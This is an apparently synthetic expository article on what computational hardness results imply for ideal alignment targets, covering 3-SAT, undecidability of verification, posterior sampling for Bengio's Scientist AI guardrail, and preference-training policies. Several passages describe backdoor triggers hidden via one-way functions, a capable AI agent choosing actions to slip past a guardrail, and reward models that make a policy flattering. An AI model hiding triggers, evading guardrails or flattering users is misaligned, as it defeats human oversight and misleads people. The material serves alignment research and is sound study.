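# What computational hardness results imply for reaching ideal alignment targets

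## The argument from computational hardness to limits on alignment

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Alignment researchers often state their goals as ideals, in the form they would choose if computing power were unlimited, and complexity theorists can then work out how much computation those ideals would require. For many of them the general problem is intractable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with its size. These results usually rest on a standard but unproven assumption. Some researchers conclude from them that alignment itself is out of reach, while others conclude that the goals need restating.

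An alignment goal in this exact form is an ideal target. Six of them matter here:

- The system reasons from the exact posterior, the probability distribution over hypotheses once all the evidence is in.
- A language model draws its responses from exactly the policy that maximises its preference-training objective.
- The model keeps its good behaviour under distribution shift, when the inputs it meets in use differ from those it met in training.
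- Its developers have a proof that the network meets a stated condition on every input in a given region, a task that researchers call verification.
- Its developers know that it contains no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs meeting a secret condition, the trigger.
- People and AI systems come to full agreement on what matters, or a human who judges a debate between AI systems always picks the right answer.

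Getting from a hardness theorem about one of these targets to a limit on real systems takes five premises.

1. Meeting the target exactly means solving every instance of some family of problems.
2. That family is hard in the worst case: every efficient algorithm fails on some instances.
3. The instances that training produces are no easier.
4. Side information, such as a record of training or the freedom to choose the architecture, does not help.
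5. No weaker target is good enough.

If all five premises hold, the target is out of reach. The theorems mostly establish premise 2, and the others need separate support. Even premise 1 is easier to dispute than it looks, because a developer who wants a proof about one particular network has to solve only one instance of the problem, and would have to solve every instance only to build a checker that works on any network.

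### Complexity classes and reductions, through 3-SAT

The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula over variables that can each be true or false. Its clauses are joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The task is to find out whether some choice of values makes every clause true. For instance:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

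Making a and c true and b false works here, whatever the value of d. Four variables give only 16 combinations to try, but n variables give 2^n, so each extra variable doubles the number. The table compares the time needed to try 2^n combinations with the time needed for n³ steps, on a computer that handles a billion combinations or steps a second.

| Variables (n) | n³ | 2^n | Time to try all 2^n |
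|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27,000 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 60 | 216,000 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |
| 300 | 27 million | 2.0 × 10^90 | 6 × 10^73 years |

A computer twice as fast gains one variable. An algorithm that needed only n³ steps would finish the bottom row in 27 milliseconds.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the formula, but most researchers believe it is not in P. coNP contains the NP questions with the yes and no answers swapped, such as whether a formula has no satisfying assignment. One satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows a kind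 of short proof that would confirm every correct yes. The question "Does this system never misbehave?" is similar, because a single bad input proves that the answer is no, but proving a yes requires showing that the system behaves well on all inputs.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy is one step further up and contains problems in which "every" and "some" alternate. An example is deciding, for a 3-SAT formula whose variables are split into two groups, whether every setting of the first group has some setting of the second that satisfies the formula. No short proof is known for either a yes or a no answer. Counting satisfying assignments is at least as hard as any problem in the hierarchy. Such counting problems form the class #P, and they come up whenever the target involves an exact probability.

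Theorists compare problems by reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. A reduction from 3-SAT to this kind of problem starts with a formula of m clauses and creates one user for each of the three terms in each clause. Two users are friends if their terms come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "a" and "not a" would. A group of m mutual friends then contains one term from every clause and no contradictions, so making those terms true satisfies the formula. Conversely, every satisfying assignment gives such a group. Anyone who could find these groups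 quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, so this kind of problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, and either all of them have efficient algorithms or none do.

Reductions have a limitation that bears on premise 3. The friendship network in the example was constructed to encode a formula, so the proof gives no information about the friendships of actual people. Similarly, a proof that encodes 3-SAT in the weights of a neural network gives no information about networks trained in practice.

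### Worst cases, typical cases and learning

A worst-case hardness result shows that hard instances exist, but not how common they are. Average-case hardness is a stronger claim about a stated distribution, for example that every efficient algorithm fails on a sizeable share of formulas drawn at random with n variables and 4n clauses. Smoothed analysis lies between the two. An adversary chooses a formula, random noise flips a small fraction of its negations, and the analyst measures how hard the resulting formula is. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method, a procedure for linear optimisation, works well in practice. Contrived inputs make the method take exponential time, but a little noise removes those inputs.

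P ≠ NP is a claim only about the worst case. Fortnow points out that it could be true while 3-SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. Trained networks fit none of the three measures neatly, because an adversary usually doesn't pick them and training draws them from a distribution that nobody has written down.

Cryptographers need typical instances to be hard, because a cipher that can be broken for most keys fails to protect most of its users. Their basic object is the one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert on a typical output. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, since computing the product is fast but recovering the primes from it appears to take an ordinary computer a very long time. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but whether the converse holds is unknown. One-way functions matter for alignment because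 they let a person deliberately create hard instances, which is useful for hiding a trigger in a network. Given a one-way function f, the person picks a secret x and publishes only f(x).

The usual standard for learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of rules if, given enough random labelled examples from any source, it produces, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. Learning is efficient if the running time is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The VC dimension of the class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it. A class can have a small VC dimension, so that a modest sample is enough to determine a good rule, even though no efficient algorithm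 can find that rule.

### Undecidable, intractable, or short of data

Arguments about the limits of alignment draw on three obstacles, which have different remedies. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, even with unlimited time. It is intractable if correct algorithms exist but take too long. The third obstacle is that sometimes the data do not determine the answer. For example, someone who has seen only half the clauses of a 3-SAT formula may need to see the rest to tell whether the whole formula has a satisfying assignment, however fast their computer is.

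*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that no verifier can read the code of any AI program and decide whether its output will be acceptable on every input. The proof assumes that somebody has already turned human wishes into a computable judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. If such a verifier existed, a programmer could write an AI program that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. The program would return something the judge function rejects if the verifier classifies it as aligned, and only acceptable outputs if the verifier classifies it as misaligned, so the verifier would be wrong either way. This result is a case of Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs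 compute.

The undecidability result depends on the word "arbitrary". As Melo and colleagues note, an ordinary feed-forward network always stops after a fixed amount of computation, and if its input has L bits, one can test all 2^L inputs with the judge. The question is then decidable, and the remaining obstacle is the one shown in the right-hand column of the table above. They try to preserve some of the undecidability result's force by arguing that checking any finite computer takes a much bigger one, which would need checking in turn. But that argument is about how much computation is needed, and so about intractability.

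They respond to the theorem by proposing a wrapper that runs the judge on each output as it appears and substitutes a harmless default whenever an output fails. Any program that always halts is then aligned by construction. More generally, they propose starting from components with proven properties and combining them only by operations that preserve the proof, which yields infinitely many systems with guarantees. A language model running as an agent, with each step feeding the next, may loop forever, so they would put a hard limit on the number of steps. For the undecidable version of the argument, this amounts to denying premise 4, because freedom to choose the architecture does help. The approach requires a judge function that somebody has managed to write down and that runs fast enough to check every output. A judge that checks one output at a time could also miss harm that builds up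 over an agent's many steps.

### The pessimistic reading

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) draws the most pessimistic conclusion from results of this kind. It claims that even where a target is explicit, building or certifying a system that satisfies it across open-ended use is generally infeasible. As evidence, Großmann notes that checking a program against a specification in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about behaviour over time, is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, and for one idealised type of transformer, the architecture behind language models, it is complete for a class that allows exponential memory. Großmann also reports a 2026 paper by Ayushi Agarwal,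 who proved that deciding whether an alignment property holds over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures as powerful as a general computer. Agarwal also proved that finitely many observations cannot in general certify such a property when the range of inputs is unbounded, a limit on data that faster computers would not remove.

Filtering in the style of Melo and colleagues also faces computational limits, according to Großmann, who cites work by Sarah Ball and others. They constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones, and found settings in which filtering the outputs is also intractable.

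Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify, but still defends worst-case analysis as appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee, since such a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. This defence conflates the worst input to a given network, which a guarantee must cover, with the worst network, which the hardness theorems concern. There may be a proof covering every input of the network a developer actually has, and a feasible way to find it, even if no procedure finds such proofs for all networks. Premise 3 therefore still needs evidence about what training produces.

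The paper offers more on premise 5. Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be enough, because tiny failure rates add up. A model that fails once in a million uses, and handles a billion uses a day, fails a thousand times a day. A system that can copy itself could spread one failure to many others, and competition may favour systems that drift from their original behaviour. These points rule out some weaker targets but not all, since the acceptable failure rate depends on what a failure does, and Großmann agrees that many applications can tolerate imperfect behaviour.

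The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) starts from a similar fact. In effect, it accepts premise 2 but tries to refute premise 5. Its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, notes that even basic Bayesian inference over graphs of polynomial size takes exponential time in general. It concludes that formal results will probably need weaker notions of success, such as requiring that an observer with limited computing power be unable to distinguish a system's outputs from those of the true posterior.

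### The assumptions in late 2026

Intractability results usually depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, that 3-SAT takes fully exponential time, or that some cryptographic problem is hard on typical instances. AI systems settled or weakened several conjectures of this kind in the autumn of 2026.

P versus NP was still open in early December, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*. Fortnow is confident that P ≠ NP and expects no proof soon. Gasarch gives the two usual reasons for believing that P ≠ NP in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem without success, and finding one would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Gasarch stresses that neither reason is a proof. After OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October, Fortnow observed in Computational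 Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them made progress on P versus NP. However, one of the solutions, a proof of the unique games conjecture, affects premise 5. The conjecture is that, for a certain type of constraint, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the constraints can be satisfied together from systems in which very few can. Theorists had used it to show that many problems are hard even to approximate, and those results now depend only on P ≠ NP.

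The hardness of counting problems now has some unconditional support. In late November Anthropic and then OpenAI published computer-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The proofs concern the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, the kind of problem that makes up the class #P. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that any circuit that computes the permanent of an n × n matrix using only additions and multiplications has size at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, which grows faster than every polynomial. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so #P problems could in principle still be easy for them.

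The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) is false. It stated that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), and many papers relied on it when they wanted to say how slow an algorithm must be, beyond merely "not polynomial". The refutation came on 26 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A day later Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October with no human input. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's version as a polynomial times

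$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the speed-up does not contradict P ≠ NP. It also does not extend to all of NP. Translating the travelling-salesman problem into 3-SAT, for example, adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

The claimed refutation of ETH changes nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It does matter for theory, because lower bounds derived from ETH have lost their support, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true. Proofs that a problem is NP-hard are unaffected.

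This autumn, cryptographic assumptions were challenged more than other hardness assumptions, and results about hidden triggers depend on them most. One widely used assumption is that it is hard to solve learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. This is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Practical systems often use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern saves space and time. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n), which is far below exponential. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, the attack would need far more than 2^1000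 quantum operations at the sizes in the current US post-quantum standards, which is more than earlier attacks need. The speed-up also appears only as the standards' components grow, whereas the standards reach higher security by adding components of a fixed size.

Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and other parts of its work strengthened the theoretical case for them. On ordinary computers, the results for structured lattices are less severe. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote when prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart, turns the ETH refutation into an attack on some structured versions of Learning with Errors. Like the refutation, the attack applies only from an astronomically large problem size, and the document disclaims any practical use.

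On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a more immediate warning that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results.

How much this affects alignment depends on which assumption a given theorem uses. The existence of one-way functions is a much safer assumption than the security of any particular scheme, because it fails only if every candidate fails, and none of the autumn's attacks comes close to showing that. The attacks therefore don't weaken theorems that need only some one-way function. A theorem that needs learning with errors is safer if it relies on the unstructured version. Where a trigger's concealment depends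 on a cryptographic problem, a practical attack on that problem could help people find the trigger.

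## Sampling from the exact posterior

Bayes' rule fixes how much weight each hypothesis h deserves once the evidence D is in. It multiplies the prior, which is the hypothesis's probability before the evidence, by the likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. It then rescales the products so that they add up to one:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

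To answer a question, a system averages the answers that follow from each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' posterior probabilities. It meets the ideal target if it reports exactly that average. If it samples answers instead of reporting probabilities, it must produce each answer with exactly that answer's posterior probability. The denominator in Bayes' rule takes the most computation because it is a sum over every hypothesis, and n yes-or-no unknowns give 2^n hypotheses.

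The most developed proposal for a system near this target is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a non-agentic system, one that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, under a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description. An inference machine, a neural network, then answers questions by approximating the average over those theories. The system could help scientists and also serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action whenever the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

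The safety argument for using the posterior starts with the problem of overconfidence. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally simple, and an action has a 10% chance of causing a disaster under one and no chance under the other. The posterior probability of disaster is 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. Ordinary training rewards both theories equally, and a network that happens to learn the harmless one will output a risk of zero.

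A further reason to want the exact posterior is that it leaves no room for hidden goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require a training objective that reaches zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every query. When it reaches zero, the prior and the data determine every answer, so the predictor can't choose answers to steer events. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the posterior is in general an intractable target.

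### Belief networks

The classical hardness results concern belief networks, graphs that record how the probability of each variable depends on a few others. Whether grass is wet, for example, may depend on rain and on a sprinkler. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. The 3-SAT formula from the previous section can be turned into a belief network in which each of its four variables is a fair coin flip, further nodes check the clauses one by one, and a last node is true if all the clauses hold. Ten of the 16 outcomes satisfy the formula, so the last node is true with probability 10/16. Anyone who could compute this probability exactly for every such network could count the satisfying assignments of every formula.

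A rough estimate is easy in this example, since one can flip the coins a few thousand times and count. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard when the network is conditioned on evidence. Suppose the network also includes a very unlikely event, such as 2n further coins all landing heads, which has probability 4^(-n). The evidence is that either the original coins satisfied the formula or the unlikely event occurred. If the formula has any satisfying assignment, the first explanation is at least 2^n times as likely as the second, so its posterior probability is close to 1. If the formula has none, that probability is 0. An estimate within 0.4 of the true value would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve 3-SAT. Flipping coins no longer helps, because almost no run produces the evidence.

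Both theorems are about the worst case, and the hard networks are formulas in disguise.

### Conditioning a diffusion model

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) proved a hardness result closer to modern practice in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to remove noise from data. For each noise level σ, it approximates the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the noised data's probability density. It can then generate a new sample in polynomial time by starting from pure noise and following the scores as σ shrinks.

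Many applications, such as filling in a damaged photograph or reconstructing an MRI scan, start from a measurement y = Ax + noise of an unknown image x. The measurement consists of m linear combinations of the d coordinates of x, each with Gaussian noise of size β. The diffusion model supplies the prior, and the task is to draw x from the posterior given y.

An example suggests why exact posterior sampling could be hard. Let f be a one-way function, let s be a random string of +1s and −1s, and let the data be pairs (s, f(s)). We can easily draw a pair by picking s and computing f(s). But if we measure only f(s), a posterior sample must contain an input that f maps to that value, so drawing one means inverting f.

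This example is not enough to prove a theorem about diffusion models, because a diffusion model has to represent the prior well at every noise level. At intermediate levels, many pairs could have produced the same noisy point, and the score there combines contributions from all of them. It is unclear how a network of reasonable size could compute this. The difficulty might then lie in representing the prior, in which case the example would not be evidence about how hard it is to condition a good model.

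Gupta and colleagues repaired the example by changing how the data encode f(s). Each bit of s becomes a coordinate near +R or −R, for a large R. Each bit of f(s) becomes a number drawn from a discretised Gaussian, a standard bell curve restricted to values spaced ε apart. The bit sets the Gaussian's phase, which is how far these values are shifted from multiples of ε. The shift is zero for a bit of +1 and ε/2 for a bit of −1.

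The scores are now easy to compute at every noise level:

- Noise well above ε blurs the spaced values into an ordinary bell curve, whichever bit they encode. All the coordinates then behave independently, and the score has a simple form.
- Noise well below R leaves the clusters for different strings s far apart. A network can read s off the signs of the first coordinates, compute f(s), and work out the score from there.

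With a small enough ε and a large enough R, the two ranges overlap, so a polynomial-size network covers them all. Conditioning is still hard, because a posterior sampler could be used to invert f. To invert f at a value z, one encodes the bits of z as phases, adds a little noise, gives the result to the sampler as a measurement, and reads s from the signs of the first coordinates of the output. The phases can still be read as long as the measurement noise is much smaller than ε.

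The theorems apply even to samplers that make some errors. For nine measurements in ten, the sampler's outputs only have to be within a distance of 1/10 of true posterior samples, with probability at least 9/10. If one-way functions exist, then for any m between d^0.01 and d/2 there are a distribution and a measurement for which every such sampler takes superpolynomial time, even though a polynomial-size diffusion model represents the distribution well. If some one-way function on m bits takes exponential time to invert, the sampler takes time 2^Ω(m), where the exponent grows at least in proportion to m.

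The stronger assumption can hold for fewer functions now that the exponential-time hypothesis has been refuted. If a circuit computes f with a number of gates proportional to m, inverting f amounts to solving a 3-SAT formula whose size is also proportional to m, which the new algorithms do in 2^o(m) time. Functions that need larger circuits may still take exponential time to invert. The refutation does not affect the superpolynomial theorem.

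Scientist AI separates describing how the world works from answering questions about it. Bengio and colleagues argue that the description takes a far smaller model than the answers do. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. The construction with f is an extreme case, with a world model that takes little compute to run and questions that nobody can answer efficiently. They propose amortised inference, which means training a network once, with a lot of compute, so that each later answer takes little. The theorems still apply, because training followed by answering is itself an algorithm. If both steps took polynomial time, together they would invert f in polynomial time.

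On premise 3, the result shows average-case hardness over measurements but only worst-case hardness over priors. It holds for typical measurements, but Gupta and colleagues built the prior around a one-way function, and they describe that prior as not very "nice".

### Rejection sampling

There is a simple method that always gives the right distribution. Rejection sampling draws x from the prior and computes

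$$q = e^{-\|Ax-y\|^2/2\beta^2}$$

which is 1 if x matches the measurement perfectly and falls towards 0 as the mismatch grows. It keeps x with probability q and otherwise starts again. If the draws from the prior are exact, the first x that it keeps is an exact posterior sample.

The drawback is that a matching draw can take too long to find. A random draw matches one measurement to within β with probability roughly β, and all m measurements with probability roughly β^m, so the number of draws needed grows like (c/β)^m for some constant c. With c = 1 and β = 0.1, three measurements take about a thousand draws, and 100 measurements take 10^100. A computer making a billion draws a second would need about 3 × 10^83 years for the 100 measurements.

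If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, no method can do much better than rejection sampling on the hard distributions. Every method needs 2^Ω(m) time on them, and rejection sampling takes 2^O(m log log d) time, ignoring a polynomial factor. The extra factor of log log d in the exponent is below 3 even for a million coordinates, using natural logarithms. If the constant hidden in 2^Ω(m) were 1, m = 100 would require at least 2^100 steps, which is the 40 trillion years in the earlier table.

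People still routinely run approximate posterior samplers, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the results seem decent. They conclude that any theory of why these methods work must make assumptions about the data.

### Distributions that allow efficient sampling

One set of sufficient assumptions is known for sparse linear regression. Each of n observations is a linear combination of d unknown coefficients plus noise, and many of the coefficients are zero. The prior gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero and otherwise draws it from a spread-out distribution called the slab. The posterior can have many separate peaks, and sampling from it is NP-hard in general.

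Montanari and Wu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Posterior Sampling for Sparse Linear Regression via Measure Decomposition*, introduce an auxiliary random vector φ. Their algorithm first draws φ, which under suitable conditions has a log-concave distribution. Such a distribution has a single peak and can be sampled quickly. Given φ, the coefficients are independent, so the algorithm can then draw them one at a time.

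The method requires the rows of the data matrix to be independent random vectors with no preferred direction and light tails. The noise must be comparable in size to the signal. The slab must be symmetric and log-concave, with tails that are not too thin, and n/d must exceed a constant that depends on the prior and the tails of the data. Under these conditions, the method applies with probability at least 1 − 2e^(-d) over the random choice of data matrix.

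A user can test whether a given problem falls in the easy range before sampling anything, using only the data matrix and the noise level. This means one can check premise 3 case by case for this family. Scientist AI would need a comparable test for theories written in natural language and code, where it is much less clear what the conditions would be.

*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less about the distribution and weakens the goal instead. The prior must be reasonably smooth with light tails, and the mismatch with the measurement must be a smooth convex function. The algorithm starts from samples that fit the measurement and ignore the details of the prior. It then moves them in small random steps, guided first by a heavily noised version of the prior and later by less noisy versions.

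In polynomial time, this procedure produces samples that are close to the posterior under a slightly noised prior in KL divergence, which compares the probabilities themselves. The same samples are close to the true posterior in Fisher divergence, which compares only the slopes of the log-density. Polynomial time can still be long, because under the stated bound, halving the Fisher divergence means slowing the procedure down by a factor of about 1,600.

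The method does not guarantee the correct relative weights of separate peaks in the true posterior. Slopes describe the shape of each peak but depend very little on how much probability it holds. If the true posterior has two well-separated clusters and puts almost all its weight on one, a sampler that splits its draws evenly between them still has a Fisher divergence close to zero. The KL guarantee does control the weights, but only those for the noised prior. Parulekar and colleagues point out that in the one-way-function example, enough noise makes every string s equally likely, so the samples carry no information about the inverse.

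Losing the relative weight of the peaks is a problem for a guardrail. If one peak corresponds to theories on which an action is harmful and another to theories on which it is safe, their relative weight determines the probability of harm.

### Asking only for indistinguishability

One way to make AISI's weaker target precise is to represent the bounded observer by a fixed class of tests, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each test receives a question together with either the system's answer or a sample from the true posterior. The system passes if, for every test, the acceptance rates for its answers and for the true samples differ by at most ε.

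How much this helps depends on the question. If the question is to find s given f(s), an observer can apply f to the answer and catch every failure, so the weaker target is no easier than the original. The weaker target can be easier for yes-or-no questions. Cryptographers can construct a bit that depends on s but that no efficient observer given only f(s) can distinguish from a coin flip. If only one s is consistent with f(s), the exact posterior probability that the bit is 1 is either 0 or 1, but a system that reports one half still meets the weaker target.

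A guardrail would handle that case well, since a 50% chance of harm is enough to block an action. But it can fail when the estimated risk is small. Suppose an action is harmful only if twenty such hidden bits are all 1. An efficient system would estimate the risk at 2^(-20), about one in a million, and a guardrail with a limit of one in 100,000 would allow the action. This is reasonable if such actions arise at random, because only about one in a million of them is harmful. But whoever chose s knows which actions are harmful and can propose only those.

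The safety argument therefore holds only on average, over questions from a source with no inside knowledge. That may be enough for forecasting or scientific work. It is weaker for a guardrail, which may have to screen actions proposed by a capable AI agent that is trying to get past it. The tolerance ε also has to be well below the guardrail's limit, or an error within that tolerance could hide a rare disaster.

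### Safety arguments for an approximate predictor

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues offer another weaker target, which they call epistemic caution. It rules out confidence that the posterior does not support. For a parameter ρ of 0.02, a predictor fails on a query if it puts the probability of harm below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%, or above 99% when the posterior probability is below 98%. With finite computing power, the target allows such failures on at most a small share of queries.

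Caution alone is easy to achieve, since a predictor can always answer "one half". It is harder when the predictor must also be informative enough for a guardrail to allow useful actions. Bengio and colleagues derive caution by assuming that training converges to the posterior on nearly all queries that come up in use. The hardness results cast doubt on that assumption for some priors and queries, where convergence may take exponential time.

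Their main safety theorem does not need convergence. It concerns predictors whose use behind a guardrail would lead to a specified serious harm, and bounds the probability that training has produced one at any given step:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for what happens after its answers are used. Both are plausibility arguments, and the theorem assumes the values are small.

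This makes the argument against hidden goals fairly robust to approximation, but not the argument that the guardrail catches harm. The paper explicitly leaves out uncoordinated mistakes that come from a lack of data or computing power. Intractability could also make coordinated and uncoordinated errors harder to tell apart. If a predictor has missed a theory that implies a whole class of actions is dangerous, it will underestimate the risk of every action in that class, so its errors would be coordinated even though it has no goal.

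Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that a search can miss good theories. They compare it to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where one can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They would give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it misses none of those. They also note that their intended training methods had so far worked only on short theories in narrow domains. One such method is the GFlowNet, which trains a network to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to a given score, such as prior times likelihood. According to UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a companion research agenda, nobody knows an efficient way to check how closely a trained GFlowNet fits its target, because samples from the target are themselves hard to get.

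A partial check is to see whether a predictor's answers agree with one another. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven frontier language models, none of them trained towards the posterior, on the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Here z is something the model must infer from records in the prompt, such as whether a news source is careful. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer for X with the probability calculated from its components. The average gap was about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning was not associated with better consistency.

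In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so the check can flag unreliable answers even when the true probability is unknown. But it misses a good deal of the error. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error against the true probability was about four times its average gap, measured in log-odds. The problems were also small enough to solve exactly, so they did not test how models perform on intractable ones. A predictor can also be perfectly consistent about all the theories it has found but never have found the one under which an action is dangerous.

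## Sampling the policy that preference training aims at

Preference training adjusts a language model to people's judgements of its responses. Developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Training on the score alone could damage the model's other abilities, so the objective also penalises distance from the reference model π_ref, the language model before preference training:

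$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero if the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref rarely gives. The number β > 0 sets the size of the penalty.

One can find the best policy by moving the reward inside the logarithm, which gives

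$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies are identical. So π* is the unique optimum, and any other policy falls short by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. As Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, this makes optimising the objective equivalent to sampling from π*.

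The target policy π* is also a posterior. Suppose rewards run from 0 to R, and a judge approves each response with probability e^((r−R)/β). With π_ref as the prior and the judge's approval as the evidence, Bayes' rule gives π* as the distribution of approved responses. Z has the same role as the troublesome denominator in the previous section, and sampling can also be hard here. If a reward accepts only inputs that a one-way function maps to a given value, sampling from π* is as hard as inverting the function.

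This target is ideal only relative to the reward. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, π* will produce flattering responses, and so will a perfect sampler. π* also gives a nonzero probability to every response that π_ref can give. Suppose π_ref gives a bad response (reward 0) 90% of the time and a good response (reward 1) 10% of the time. With β = 0.5, π* still gives the bad response 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, this falls to 0.04%, but a small β can also make sampling require a lot of computation.

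### Coverage of whole responses and single steps

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which here means drawing responses from π_ref until the imagined judge approves one. If R is the highest reward that any response attains, the average number of draws equals the coverage:

$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

This is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any response. A small value is good because it means the reference model already gives the wanted responses fairly often. The value never exceeds e^(R/β).

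A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Per-step coverage is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any next token, given the tokens so far. It is never larger than whole-response coverage and can be far smaller, because a factor of 2 at each of H steps can multiply to 2^H over the whole response.

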